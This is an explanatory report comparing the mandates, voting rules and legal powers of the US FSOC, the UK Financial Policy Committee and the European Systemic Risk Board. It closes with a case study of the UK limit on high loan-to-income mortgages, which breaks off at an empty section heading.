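# Financial stability councils compared: the US FSOC, the UK Financial Policy Committee and the European Systemic Risk Board

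## Why governments set up financial stability councils

A financial stability council is a standing body that looks for risks to the whole financial system and acts against them or prompts others to act. It brings together several public authorities, usually the central bank, the financial regulators and often the finance ministry. Many countries set one up after the 2008 financial crisis. Three prominent ones are the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) in the United States, the Financial Policy Committee (FPC) at the Bank of England, and the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which covers the European Union and works alongside national authorities. The three study much the same dangers but differ in how often their findings lead to requirements that regulated firms must meet by law or rule.

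### Systemic risk and macroprudential policy

Systemic risk is the risk that trouble in one part of the financial system spreads and damages the whole system and the economy. The ESRB's founding law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), treats every type of financial intermediary, market and infrastructure, not just banks, as potentially important to the system.

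A hypothetical example shows how losses spread between institutions. An investment fund has borrowed short-term money to buy mortgage bonds. Its lenders get nervous and ask for their money back, so the fund sells its bonds quickly and their price drops by 5%. A bank that has never dealt with the fund owns the same bonds. The bank has 100 in assets, including 40 of these bonds, funded by 95 of debt and 5 of capital. The price drop costs it 2, leaving capital of 3 against assets of 98. To get back to its old capital ratio of 5%, the bank must either find new investors, which is hard in a panic, or shrink its assets to 60. It stops making loans and sells bonds, which lowers their price again and causes the same problem for other owners.

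Everyone in this story acted reasonably after the trouble began. A supervisor responsible only for the bank would probably have urged it to rebuild its capital ratio, which is how the trouble spread. Supervision that focuses on the safety and soundness of individual firms is called microprudential, while macroprudential policy is regulation aimed at the stability of the financial system as a whole. A macroprudential authority would have asked, years earlier, how many indebted firms owned the same bonds. It might have made the bank hold extra capital in the good years and let it use that capital in the panic, so that it did not have to sell.

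The two approaches can conflict because they use many of the same tools. *Elements of Effective Macroprudential Policies* (2016), a joint paper by the International Monetary Fund, the Financial Stability Board and the Bank for International Settlements, says this can happen both in booms and in times of stress. It also splits systemic risk into two dimensions. One builds up over time, as credit and asset prices push each other upward. The other is structural, and comes from the links between firms and the size of a few of them.

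### What the 2008 crisis showed about regulators

Most of the large American firms that got into trouble in 2008 had a federal supervisor, according to the US Treasury's reform plan of 2009. Its *Executive Summary of Financial Regulatory Reform* attributes the failure to how the government had divided the work. Each agency watched its own sector or type of legal entity, and none considered protecting the whole system to be its job. Supervisors of banking groups concentrated on the bank inside the group. Investment banks could opt for a different regulator with weaker limits on borrowing. The insurer AIG avoided serious supervision of the group as a whole because the law did not count its deposit-taking companies as banks. Hedge funds were outside the framework. Derivatives traded privately between firms became a major channel of contagion, although many people had thought they would spread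 risk to those best able to carry it. When AIG and the investment bank Lehman Brothers ran out of money, the government saw only two options, emergency public funding or bankruptcy. It provided funding for AIG, while Lehman went bankrupt.

Europe had the same problem across national borders. The European Commission's *The mission and organisation of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2014) describes supervision that remained fragmented by country and paid too little attention to interdependence. According to the preamble to the ESRB's founding law, various authorities were already doing macroprudential analysis, but no mechanism existed to ensure that warnings were "followed up and translated into action".

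The Treasury's account needs some care because it was used to argue for a new council with the Treasury in the chair. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025) observes that such a council can help regulators see beyond their own remits, but can also help a Treasury Secretary press an agenda on agencies that are supposed to be independent. Still, the basic diagnosis of gaps between agencies had support on both sides of the Atlantic, and new institutions followed quickly. Congress created FSOC in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, and the council first met that October. The ESRB began operations on 20 January 2011, during the European sovereign debt crisis. In Britain, an interim FPC first met in June 2011, and the committee received its statutory powers on 1 April 2013.

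### Inaction bias

Bringing regulators together in a council addresses the gaps between them but does not make them act. A preventive measure immediately reduces banks' earnings and stops some households from getting the mortgage they wanted. Its benefit, a milder crisis or none at all, is uncertain and comes later, and nobody can point to it afterwards. The tendency to delay preventive measures for these reasons is called inaction bias. In *Macroprudential Communication*, the IMF economist Nier (2025) traces the idea to his own 2011 paper and adds that political pressures compound the bias.

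*Inaction in Macroprudential Supervision*, by the legal scholar Schammo (2019), is the fullest treatment of inaction. It starts with a case for doing nothing, drawn from the theory of investment. A firm that can invest today or next year gives up the chance to learn more first if it invests today. Waiting makes sense if the future is uncertain, the step is hard to undo, and the decision-maker can choose when to act. These conditions can all apply to a financial stability council. It does not know where the economy is heading or exactly how its tools work, the business that its measures prevent may never come back, and reversing a measure quickly would hurt its credibility.

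The trouble with this defence is that it assumes useful information will turn up while the council waits. The council may well get news about the housing market, but authorities can only learn how a new lending limit affects lenders by using it. A financial crisis is also hard to undo, and delay may leave fewer measures to choose from. Schammo cites a Bank of England working paper in which Bahaj and Foulis conclude that genuine uncertainty calls for a more active policy, to prepare for the worst case. He does not fully side with them, because overzealous policy also harms borrowers and businesses, and a council that seemed to be experimenting on markets would lose standing.

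A delay can be reasonable, but it can also result from capture, in which an organised group gets officials to serve its interests over the public's. Schammo thinks macroprudential decisions are especially vulnerable to capture because the measures reduce industry profits and officials have nothing tangible to show in return. Elections give any politicians involved a further reason to think short-term, particularly when a measure makes credit harder to get. Capture can also occur without pressure, when supervisors who spend years with an industry adopt its views without noticing. All these delays look alike from outside. It is unclear how common the bias towards inaction is, and Schammo does not try to prove or disprove that it exists among national authorities, since decisions not to act are harder to observe than decisions to act.

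This is why institutional design gets so much attention. If several agencies share the job and none of them clearly owns it, the IMF's *Staff Guidance Note on Macroprudential Policy* (2014) warns, each will put too little into finding and reducing systemic risk, because no one is fully responsible when the crisis comes. Its remedies are to give the task to a named body, write a clear objective into law, and require published records that let outsiders see whether the body is doing its job. (Nier led the team that wrote the note, so it and his slides are not independent of each other.)

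A more radical remedy would be to tie the decision to an indicator instead of leaving it to officials. The countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB) is extra capital that banks must hold when risks build up and that authorities can release in a downturn. International guidance links it to the gap between a country's ratio of credit to GDP and the long-run trend of that ratio. But the gap can stay negative for years, as Nier points out, and an authority that followed it mechanically could leave banks with no buffer when a shock arrived. Most countries therefore use indicators as prompts and leave the decision to officials' judgement. That is probably right, but it allows the bias to affect decisions again.

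### From analysis to effect

To address a risk, authorities must detect it, agree on it, choose a tool, impose the measure on firms, and keep it in force.

Detecting systemic risk depends on data that separate regulators hold and sometimes cannot legally share. No single indicator is sufficient, although the IMF, FSB and BIS rate fast mortgage growth combined with rising house prices as a strong signal. Agreement is also difficult because members have different responsibilities. A banking supervisor worries about the firms it supervises, and a finance minister about voters. Councils tend to vote by simple or qualified majority because requiring unanimity could prevent them from acting.

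Authorities can often use only the tools the law already provides. The main types are capital requirements, limits on borrowing relative to income or home value, and liquidity rules, which make banks keep assets they can quickly turn into cash. Creating the legal basis for any of these can take time and political debate, so an authority that starts only when the danger is acute will probably be late. Starting gently also helps. Ireland and the UK both set mortgage limits that did not constrain most borrowers at first, expecting them to constrain more borrowers if lending became looser.

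Then someone with legal authority over firms has to write the rule and set the date it takes effect. Nier compared the average time between announcement and effect for measures that countries announced from 2016 to 2023. Broad measures such as the CCyB had long lead times when authorities tightened them, measures aimed at one sector had much shorter ones, and loosening took effect fastest. A long lead time is not in itself a sign of weakness, because banks need time to build capital and an authority that gives them a year is not trying to slow lending immediately.

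Keeping a measure in force raises a subtler problem, because some measures are designed to be released. The countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB), for example, is meant to be cut in a downturn. But loosening a measure too early can set off the original risk again, according to the IMF staff note, and some writers count early loosening as another form of inaction bias. Tools aimed at structural risks should rarely need loosening. A measure can also lose its effect while still in force, as lending moves to firms that it does not cover.

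### The range of powers

A council's legal powers determine how far it can get through these steps without someone else's consent. The powers are listed below, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Power | What the council can do | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|---|
| Convene | Bring authorities together to share information | Nothing |
| Publish a warning | State publicly that a risk is serious | Nothing |
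| Recommend | Propose a specific action | Nothing |
| Recommend with comply or explain | Propose a specific action and call for a response | Follow it or give reasons for not doing so |
| Direct a regulator | Order a regulator to use a specified tool | Carry out the order |
| Set a tool directly | Fix the requirement itself | Firms must meet it |

The IMF, FSB and BIS classify plain warnings and recommendations as soft powers, comply-or-explain recommendations as semi-hard, and the powers in the last two rows as hard. They judge that soft powers alone are unlikely to be enough. Hard powers avoid the delay of persuading another authority, and a council that holds them can credibly threaten to use them.

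Recommendations can be useful even to a council with hard powers. Legislatures usually limit hard powers to a short list of well-defined tools, whereas a recommendation can concern almost anything, including a tax break that encourages debt or a law that leaves some firms unregulated. A recommendation can also help the regulator that receives it, because an agency that wants to tighten a rule can cite the council's support when the industry objects.

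The three councils are at different points on this range. The FPC is at the strongest end because it can direct a regulator and set a tool. The ESRB can go no further than comply or explain, which it calls "act or explain". FSOC mostly makes recommendations, but it also has a power that does not fit the table. It can designate a nonbank financial company that it decides could threaten US financial stability. The Federal Reserve then supervises the company and writes the standards for it.

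Experts disagree about whether "comply or explain" is strong enough to overcome inaction bias. The ESRB's *Building on a decade of success* (2024), written by senior ESRB figures, argues that it is. It says national authorities act early because they know that a recommendation would otherwise follow, and that only one jurisdiction has ever been rated non-compliant. But this is a self-assessment, and compliance could also be high because recommendations asked for little or came late. The economists Rochelle Edge and Nellie Liang are more sceptical. Their study, as summarised in Brookings' *Who is in charge of financial stability*, found that most financial stability councils are built more to share information than to act.

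### Five questions for any decision

Arguments of this kind are hard to settle in general terms, and a council's formal powers are a poor guide to what it gets done. Specific decisions are better evidence, and they can be compared across these three very different bodies on five points: who decided, under what power, whether a rule bound firms, how long the decision took, and whether it lasted.

The council is often not the body that decided on a measure. A regulator may have been planning it anyway, or may have acted under a threat that never had to become an order, in which case the power that mattered was never formally used. A measure does not count as binding on firms if the council only named a risk in its annual report, or if a regulator accepted a recommendation in principle but went no further. The time taken has two parts, from the council's first public statement of the risk to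 a decision, and from the decision to the date when firms had to comply. Any inaction bias would show up in the first part. When a measure ends, the reason matters more than the date. Authorities plan from the start to release a buffer in a recession, but if a measure ends because a court struck it down or a new chair disliked it, that is evidence about the council's design.

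## Mandates, members and legal powers side by side

FSOC's legal basis is Title I of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the FPC's is Part 1A of the Bank of England Act 1998, and the ESRB's is Regulation 1092/2010. Parliament added Part 1A through the Financial Services Act 2012, and the EU amended its regulation in 2019, changing parts of the ESRB's mandate and governance. The three bodies' objectives look similar at first reading, but their voting rules and powers differ.

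### Objectives and what they leave open

The U.S. Code (2023) gives FSOC three purposes, which are to "identify risks" to US financial stability, to "promote market discipline" and to "respond to emerging threats". Promoting market discipline means ending shareholders' and creditors' expectation that the government will shield them from losses when a large financial company fails. The FPC and the ESRB have no equivalent task. Most of FSOC's 14 duties involve monitoring, sharing information, recommending and reporting. "Respond" is the closest the purposes come to an instruction to act, and the law does not specify what response would be enough.

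The Dodd-Frank Act does not define financial stability, as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who chairs FSOC, points out in his letter opening the Financial Stability Oversight Council's *2025 Annual Report* (2025). He argues that stability also depends on long-term growth and "economic security", and that the council should therefore consider whether existing regulation places undue burdens on the economy. The Act gives him some support, because one of the council's 14 duties is to recommend ways to improve the efficiency and competitiveness of financial markets as well as their stability. Still, Congress created FSOC after a crisis that the Treasury at the time blamed on gaps in regulation. Because the Act leaves the objective undefined, a later chair can have the council look for excess regulation too.

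The FPC's objective is more direct. Under the *Bank of England Act 1998*, its main responsibility includes the "taking of action to remove or reduce" systemic risks in order to protect and enhance the resilience of the UK financial system. Subject to that, it must support the government's economic policy. The Act defines a systemic risk as a risk to the stability of all or a significant part of the UK financial system, wherever the risk comes from. It names three sources in particular: structural features (such as connections between institutions), the distribution of risk within the financial sector, and unsustainable growth in leverage, debt or credit.

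The Act does not, however, require or authorise the FPC to act in ways that the committee itself thinks would probably do significant harm to the financial sector's capacity to contribute to growth in the medium or long term. Part 1A does not define stability or set a threshold for significant harm. The Treasury partly fills these gaps. At least once a year, it must specify the government's economic policy and make recommendations about the stability objective. In *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee* (2025), Chancellor Rachel Reeves describes the purpose of stability as avoiding serious interruptions to payments, to lending between savers and borrowers, and to insurance. The FPC must respond to each recommendation in writing, reporting that it has acted or intends to act, or explaining why it will not. The government can therefore, in effect, require the committee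 to comply or explain, but cannot use these recommendations to give it orders.

The ESRB's task is to "contribute to the prevention or mitigation of systemic risks", so as to avoid "periods of widespread financial distress". It can only contribute because other authorities have to take the measures. The ESRB must also help the EU's internal market to work smoothly and so support the financial sector's contribution to growth. Its founding regulation defines systemic risk by the damage that a disruption could do to the internal market and the real economy, but sets no threshold for responding. The board is to issue a warning when it judges a risk to be significant. A 2024 review of the ESRB by senior figures set the goal of a framework clear enough for outsiders to tell from a change in the indicators whether a warning would follow, which presumably they could not yet do.

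### Members and votes

FSOC has ten voting members, whom the U.S. Code's section *Financial Stability Oversight Council established* lists:

- the Treasury Secretary, who chairs the council;
- the heads of the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the National Credit Union Administration, which oversee banks and credit unions;
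- the heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversee markets;
- the heads of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the Federal Housing Finance Agency;
- an independent insurance expert, whom the President appoints for six years with the Senate's consent.

Five more members advise without a vote. Two are the directors of the Treasury's Office of Financial Research (OFR) and Federal Insurance Office, and the other three are state regulators, one each for insurance, banking and securities.

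FSOC decides by simple majority unless the law specifies otherwise. To designate a nonbank company, it needs the votes of two-thirds of the voting members then serving, including the Treasury Secretary. That means seven votes when all ten seats are filled, but vacancies can reduce the number. Nine members, none of them an insurance expert, signed the statement to Congress in the 2025 annual report, and two-thirds of nine would be six votes. Three of the nine were acting heads of their agencies, who have the same vote as permanent heads.

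As chair, the Treasury Secretary also usually sets the agenda and sets FSOC's budget, according to the Congressional Research Service. The bylaws published by the U.S. Treasury put the Secretary in charge of the council's staff, subject to the council's oversight. A less obvious weakness on the members' side is that each agency head votes alone, even if a bipartisan commission runs the agency. The SEC chair can support an FSOC recommendation to the SEC and then lose the vote on it among the SEC's own commissioners.

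The FPC has 13 members, 12 of whom vote. Six of the voting members are Bank of England officials: the Governor, the four deputy governors, and an executive responsible for analysing threats to financial stability. The chief executive of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial markets and firms' conduct, also votes. The Chancellor appoints the other five voting members, who are external and must have relevant knowledge or experience. There were four external members until 2016. A Treasury representative sits on the committee but cannot vote.

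The Governor, as chair, must seek consensus wherever possible. If the Governor concludes that the committee cannot reach it, the members present decide by majority, and the chair has a second, casting vote in a tie. In judging whether there is consensus, the chair must disregard any view that the Treasury's representative has expressed. The government can therefore take part in the discussion but cannot block a decision. If the Bank's six officials voted together at a full meeting, the external members and the FCA could at most tie with them six to six, and the Bank would win on the Governor's casting vote.

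The ESRB is much larger, with 78 member institutions and 37 votes on its General Board. Members include the central banks and financial supervisors of the EU and the wider European Economic Area, the European Central Bank (ECB), the European Commission, and the three EU authorities that coordinate the supervision of banking, insurance and securities markets. The ECB's president chairs the board by law. The chair and two vice-chairs of a scientific committee made up mainly of academics each have one vote. Since 2019 the ECB's banking supervision arm and the Single Resolution Board, which handles failing banks, have taken part without a vote.

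The board generally reaches consensus but can decide by majority. The founding regulation requires two-thirds of the votes cast to adopt a recommendation or make a warning public. This is similar to FSOC's threshold for designation, except that the ESRB's chair has no veto. Many board members lead authorities that could receive a recommendation, which is one reason the ESRB's size and composition have been reviewed repeatedly.

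### What the FPC can set, direct and recommend

The FPC itself sets one requirement, the UK rate of the countercyclical capital buffer. It has been responsible for this since May 2014.

The FPC imposes its other binding measures by giving a direction to the FCA or to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. The regulator must comply as soon as reasonably practicable and report back on how it has done so. Under the *Bank of England Act 1998*, a direction must apply to all regulated firms or to a class of them, never to a named firm. The Act allows the FPC to recommend how and when the regulator should implement a direction, but not to dictate either. The FPC also cannot order a regulator to do anything outside the regulator's legal powers. It must review every direction within 12 months, and each year after that, to consider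 whether to revoke it.

The FPC cannot choose which tools it can direct regulators to use. The Treasury proposes each one in a draft order, normally after consulting the committee, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the draft before the Treasury makes the order. In urgent cases the Treasury can make the order first, but it lapses after 28 days, not counting longer parliamentary breaks, unless both Houses approve it. The FPC can use an approved tool without another vote, for example by tightening or loosening a limit on mortgages relative to income. It must publish a policy statement for each tool, but in urgent cases it can act before the statement is ready.

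One of these statements, the Bank of England's *The Financial Policy Committee’s powers over housing tools* (2015), sets out the tools that the FPC had by July 2015:

- **Sectoral capital requirements**, available since April 2013. The FPC can have banks hold extra capital against particular kinds of lending. The *Explanatory Note* to the order lists residential property, commercial property and exposures to other financial firms.
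- **Leverage ratio requirements.** A leverage ratio compares a bank's capital with its total exposures, without adjusting for how risky each exposure is. The order, whose explanatory note Better Regulation reproduces, prescribes four separate measures of this kind.
- **Mortgage limits for owner-occupiers**, available since April 2015. The FPC can restrict the share of new mortgages above a chosen ratio of loan to property value, or of debt to income.

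The Financial Policy Committee had also asked for power over buy-to-let mortgages, on the grounds that they are secured on the same housing stock as owner-occupier mortgages. The government wanted to consult first and added that power later.

Adding a tool to the list can take years, as the mortgage limits show. In March 2012 the interim FPC said such limits might be useful but wanted more debate before it received powers to direct them. The Chancellor announced in June 2014 that he intended to grant the powers, and the FPC submitted its proposal that September. The owner-occupier tools became available in April 2015, ten months after the Chancellor's announcement and about three years after the interim FPC first mentioned them. Part of the delay came from the interim committee's wish for more debate, not from the approval procedure. But if the FPC needed a new kind of tool quickly, it would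 have to use the urgent procedure or make a recommendation.

The FPC can make recommendations within the Bank, to the Treasury (including on new tools or on bringing more activities under regulation), to the PRA and FCA, and to any other person or body. The duty to comply or explain covers only the PRA and FCA, and only when the FPC specifies that it applies. Part 1A does not place the Treasury under this duty.

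The FPC can also recommend a measure that it has the power to direct. The Bank's policy statement gives two reasons for preferring a direction. Regulators may implement a direction faster, which matters for mortgages because borrowers and lenders may rush to complete loans before a limit takes effect. The published policy for each tool also makes the committee's decisions easier to follow.

### What FSOC can do

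FSOC cannot write requirements for firms. Its strongest power is to designate nonbank companies for Federal Reserve supervision. It designated four in 2013 and 2014, and all four had left that supervision by 2018. The council can also recommend standards to the Federal Reserve for designated companies and the largest banks.

FSOC can also designate payment, clearing and settlement systems whose failure would threaten stability, again by a two-thirds vote that includes the chair. It designated eight in 2012, among them the Depository Trust Company, which holds securities on behalf of the market, and the Options Clearing Corporation. The list has not changed since. These are FSOC's clearest case of designations that still have binding effects, because the Federal Reserve, the SEC or the CFTC sets stricter risk-management standards for the designated systems. The Congressional Research Service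 attributes the lack of controversy to how little designation changed for the systems. They keep the same main regulator and face similar requirements to before. They also gained accounts at the Federal Reserve and the ability to borrow from it.

FSOC can only recommend standards for activities that many firms share. Section 120 of the Dodd-Frank Act lets it propose new or stricter standards to the responsible agency after public consultation. The agency must adopt them or explain in writing, within 90 days, why it has not. FSOC must also tell Congress whether the agency acted, according to the text of section 120 published by Justia. If no agency has authority over the activity, FSOC can recommend legislation. In its first 15 years, FSOC used section 120 once, for money market funds in 2012.

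Section 119 deals with disputes over which agency should regulate a company, activity or product. The agencies involved can ask FSOC for a recommendation. FSOC can side with one of them or propose a compromise if two-thirds of its voting members agree, but its recommendation is not binding (FindLaw, *Resolution of supervisory jurisdictional disputes among member agencies*). No agency has ever invoked the procedure. An agency that expects to lose has no reason to ask, and even a favourable recommendation is only advice. This part of the law is surprisingly weak, given that gaps between agencies were a central complaint after 2008.

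FSOC also has several powers that it has never used. By a two-thirds vote it can suspend or set aside a rule of the CFPB that would endanger the financial system, the only case in which it can overturn another agency's rule. Others apply in emergencies:

- Under section 165(j), if FSOC finds that a company poses a grave threat to financial stability, the Federal Reserve can limit its leverage to 15 to 1. This covers designated companies and large banking groups.
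- Under section 121, the Federal Reserve can restrict the mergers, products and activities of a bank whose assets exceed $250 billion, provided that two-thirds of FSOC's members judge the bank to be a grave threat. If none of that removes the threat, the Federal Reserve can make the bank sell assets.
- Under section 716, FSOC can deny federal assistance to firms that trade swaps, a type of derivative. Two-thirds must agree, including the Treasury Secretary and the chairs of the Federal Reserve and the FDIC.

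These measures are severe, and not having used them does not prove that FSOC was reluctant to act. But they do little for prevention, because a finding of grave threat comes late in the build-up of a risk, and making one about a large bank could itself alarm the bank's lenders.

### What the ESRB can do

The ESRB must issue a warning when a systemic risk is significant and, where appropriate, recommend remedial action. Its warnings and recommendations can be general or specific, and can be addressed to the EU as a whole, one or more member states, one or more of the three EU supervisory authorities, or national supervisors. It can also recommend legislation to the Commission or to a member state. All of these recipients are public bodies, and nothing the ESRB issues places a duty on a bank or a fund.

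The ESRB's recommendations, unlike its warnings, require recipients to act or explain, and the ESRB monitors and grades their responses. By the end of 2024 it had issued four warnings and 30 recommendations on its own initiative. FSOC has used section 120 only once, but these counts slightly overstate the difference because FSOC also makes informal recommendations in its annual reports.

The ESRB's 2024 review lists 47 provisions in other EU laws that require the board to give an opinion, answer a consultation or take part in some other way. Some concern measures that a national authority wants to take, such as an extra capital buffer against a systemic risk. The reviewers doubted that all this work was necessary for a body with a small staff.

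### Access to information

FSOC has the widest legal reach for detecting risks, but weaker powers than the FPC for dealing with them. Through the Office of Financial Research, it can require reports from any bank holding company or nonbank financial company, although it must first rely on existing information whenever possible. If it still cannot tell whether a US nonbank company is a threat, it can ask the Federal Reserve to examine the company. The ESRB depends more on other authorities for data. Its reviewers asked for a change in the law to give it immediate and automatic access to detailed data held by the EU supervisory authorities. The FPC can recommend that the Treasury widen the range of firms that must provide information to the Prudential Regulation Authority.

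The table brings the main provisions together.

| | FSOC | FPC | ESRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding law | Dodd-Frank Act, Title I (2010) | Bank of England Act 1998, Part 1A (added by a 2012 Act) | Regulation 1092/2010 (amended 2019) |
| Core objective | Identify risks, promote market discipline, respond to threats | Remove or reduce systemic risks; subject to that, support government economic policy | Contribute to preventing or mitigating systemic risks |
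| Left undefined | Financial stability | Stability; how much harm to growth is "significant" | When a risk is serious enough for a warning |
| Chair | Treasury Secretary | Governor of the Bank of England | President of the ECB |
| Members | 10 voting, 5 nonvoting | 12 voting, 1 nonvoting (Treasury) | 78 institutions, 37 votes |
| Decisions | Simple majority by default; two-thirds including the chair to designate | Consensus if possible, then majority; chair has a casting vote | Usually consensus; majority possible, two-thirds for a recommendation |
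| Sets itself | No requirements for firms | Countercyclical capital buffer | No requirements for firms |
| Can make regulators act | Designation brings a company or payment system under stricter oversight | Directions on sectoral capital, leverage ratios and mortgage limits | No |
| Comply or explain | Section 120 recommendations | Recommendations to the PRA and FCA, if the FPC chooses | All recommendations |
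| Can single out a firm | Yes | No | No |
| Never used (to late 2025) | Section 119; setting aside CFPB rules; emergency powers | | |

### What the laws alone would predict

On paper, the FPC should produce the most binding rules. It can use tools Parliament has approved without anyone's consent, the PRA belongs to the same institution, and the FCA's chief executive votes on the committee. Its rules should mostly concern banks and mortgage lenders, since its tools do. It has no such advantage outside that area. For example, the Treasury has no statutory duty to reply to an FPC recommendation about pension funds, so the FPC is in a weaker position there than the ESRB would be with one of its own recommendations.

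FSOC can bring a named company under a new supervisor, which the FPC and the ESRB cannot do, but the Treasury Secretary has to agree, and each new administration brings a new Secretary. The law suggests that FSOC will take few binding actions, that these will apply to individual companies, and that they could be reversed after an election. If a risk comes from something that hundreds of firms do, FSOC has to persuade an agency to act, and the agency's head may not control its decisions.

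The ESRB is likely to issue many recommendations but no rules. How far they lead to binding action would depend on the national authorities that receive them, so results will probably vary between countries even when the risk is the same.

The laws are less useful for predicting how often the FPC would issue a direction. If the threat of a direction is enough to get the FPC's recommendations adopted, the number of directions it issues will understate its influence.

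## The UK limit on high loan-to-income mortgages, 2014 to 2026

The FPC's main limit on mortgage lending has lasted 12 years without the committee issuing a direction. In June 2014 the FPC recommended that regulators restrict loans of at least 4.5 times the borrower's income to 15% of new mortgages. This is called the loan-to-income (LTI) flow limit because it applies to new mortgages in a given period, not existing ones. It took effect about three months later. The FPC has since loosened the way the limit applies but has kept the 15% figure.

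### The June 2014 recommendations

In the spring of 2014, UK house prices were rising by about 10% a year and household debt was still high relative to income. The FPC saw no immediate threat to stability, but it worried that if prices kept rising faster than earnings, buyers would need larger loans, lenders might relax their standards to win business, and the number of heavily indebted households could grow quickly.

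Heavily indebted households can damage the economy without defaulting. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *High loan to income lending* (2026), a consultation paper, describes the danger as large cuts to consumption by an over-indebted household sector. A family with a big mortgage usually keeps paying it when interest rates rise or someone loses a job, and cuts spending on almost everything else. If many families do this at once, businesses lose customers and lay off staff, and banks then face losses on all kinds of loans.

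The Bank of England's *Record of Financial Policy Committee Meetings* (2014) sets out two recommendations. The first was that lenders should test whether borrowers could still afford their mortgages if, at any point in the first five years, the Bank of England's official interest rate (Bank Rate) was 3 percentage points higher than when they took out the loan. The second, the flow limit, was that the PRA and FCA should ensure that lenders made no more than 15% of their new residential mortgages at 4.5 times the borrower's income or more. The limit applied to lenders with more than £100 million of residential mortgage lending a year.

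Someone earning £40,000 who takes out a 25-year repayment mortgage of £180,000, exactly 4.5 times income, would pay about £854 a month at an interest rate of 3% and about £1,160 at 6%. The difference is nearly £3,700 a year, or 9% of income before tax. On a loan of £120,000, the same rise in rates would add about £2,450 a year, or 6% of income. The test was meant to stop people from taking loans they could not afford after such a rise. The flow limit would restrain the number of households exposed to the larger increase, even if all of them had passed the test.

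The FPC set the 15% cap above high loan-to-income mortgages' share of new lending at the time, to guard against a future lending boom rather than to cut lending that summer. This made the measure much easier to adopt, because few lenders had to turn anyone away at first. But the cap would do little unless lending standards loosened, so its early effects could not show whether 15% was the right number.

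### A recommendation that became a rule

The FPC could only recommend the limit in June 2014, because it had no power to direct regulators on mortgage lending. The recommendation did not bind lenders, so the PRA consulted over the summer and used its own powers to make a rule that was in force on 1 October 2014. The draft amendment to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PRA Rulebook* (2026) also relies on the PRA's general power to make rules.

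The FCA issued guidance that October for lenders outside the PRA's rules, mainly specialist firms that do not take deposits. Guidance sets out what a regulator expects and is legally weaker than a rule. The difference probably mattered little in practice, because banks and building societies make most UK mortgages.

The Treasury consulted in late 2014 on giving the FPC the power to issue directions on owner-occupiers' mortgages, and the FPC gained that power in April 2015, six months after the limit came into force. The Treasury consulted separately on buy-to-let lending from December 2015, and in late 2016 Parliament approved extending the power to cover it. The FPC can limit landlords' mortgages by their size relative to the property's value or by how far the rent covers the interest.

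As far as the published record shows, the committee has never used any of these housing powers. It changed the flow limit in 2024 and 2025 through recommendations, although the Bank had said in its policy statement that a direction might take effect faster and be easier to follow.

The committee's membership goes a long way towards explaining this. The head of the PRA is a deputy governor of the Bank and votes on the FPC, as does the chief executive of the FCA. Both regulators have therefore had a say in a recommendation before they receive it. A reserve power to give directions may also encourage cooperation, but it cannot explain the speed of the original decision, since it did not yet exist. (The Chancellor had said that June that he intended to grant it, so the regulators could at least see it coming.)

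### How the cap worked for a single lender

Under the original cap, a lender that made 10,000 new mortgages in a year could make up to 1,500 of them at 4.5 times income or more. The cap did not forbid any particular loan, so a junior doctor with good prospects could still borrow five times her salary if the lender had not reached its limit.

The number of high loan-to-income mortgages a lender could make depended on how many mortgages it made in total, which it could not fully control. If a lender made 1,500 of these loans as planned but the market slowed and its total came to only 9,000, their share would be 16.7% and the lender would breach the 15% cap. Lenders therefore kept a margin. A lender that made 1,300 such loans would stay within the cap until its total fell below about 8,670.

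From 2017 the regulators measured each lender's share over a rolling four-quarter period instead of quarter by quarter, which made it easier for lenders to manage their pipelines of applications. But lenders still kept a margin below the cap, which is one reason the market-wide share was well below the 15% allowed to each firm. Another is that some lenders had little interest in high loan-to-income mortgages, and their competitors could not use the spare allowance.

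The cap also counted loans by number, not value, so a £150,000 mortgage used as much of a lender's allowance as a £900,000 one. A lender close to its cap would have some reason to save its remaining allowance for larger, more profitable loans, which tend to go to people with higher incomes.

### What the limit did to lending

The total amount of high-LTI lending suggests that the limit is mild. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Appendices to CP6/26* (2026) puts the market covered by the policy at about 850,000 new mortgages a year, of which 76,000, or about 9%, are at high multiples. If high-LTI loans had reached the limit of 15% across the whole market, there would have been about 51,000 more of them. The BBC's *Mortgage lending rules change could help first-time buyers* gave a similar share, just under 10%, in July 2025.

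These figures cannot show how much the limit reduced lending, because nobody knows what the share would have been without it. High interest rates and ordinary credit checks also keep people from borrowing large multiples of their income. But the limit did constrain some lenders. When the PRA let individual firms apply for exemptions in 2025, it took their applications as evidence that the limit had been restricting their lending.

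It is harder to tell what happened to the customers those lenders turned away. The panel that reviews the PRA's cost-benefit analysis raised this issue in 2026, when it asked whether removing the cap on each firm would increase lending at all. Lenders with room under the cap may have been making the loans that constrained lenders declined, in which case the limit would mostly have shifted loans from one lender to another.

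José-Luis Peydró and three co-authors studied the limit's effects in the Review of Financial Studies in 2024, using loan-level records of UK mortgages. They compared lenders that the limit constrained with lenders that it did not, before and after 2014, and local areas where constrained lenders had larger or smaller market shares. Constrained lenders made fewer high-LTI loans and charged more for them, and the effect was stronger for low-income borrowers. Other lenders made up much of the shortfall, but not for low-income borrowers, who ended up with less credit overall. House prices grew more slowly in the areas most affected. After the Brexit referendum of 2016, when the housing market weakened, prices held up better in those areas and fewer low-income borrowers defaulted.

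This is fairly good evidence that the limit worked as intended, though it mainly disadvantaged poorer buyers. The comparison between areas is more convincing than a national before-and-after comparison, since interest rates and the wider economy changed everywhere at once. But the weakening after the referendum was mild, so it is not possible to determine from studies of that period how much the limit would help in a crash on the scale of 2008, which is what the FPC wanted to guard against.

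The FPC has focused on first-time buyers, and reaffirmed in November 2024 that the limit had not significantly reduced their access to mortgages. It had also found that the small lenders exempt from the limit were no more likely to lend to first-time buyers than other lenders. This is consistent with the academic findings, because many first-time buyers have good incomes and many people on low incomes never apply for a mortgage.

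### Loosening in stages

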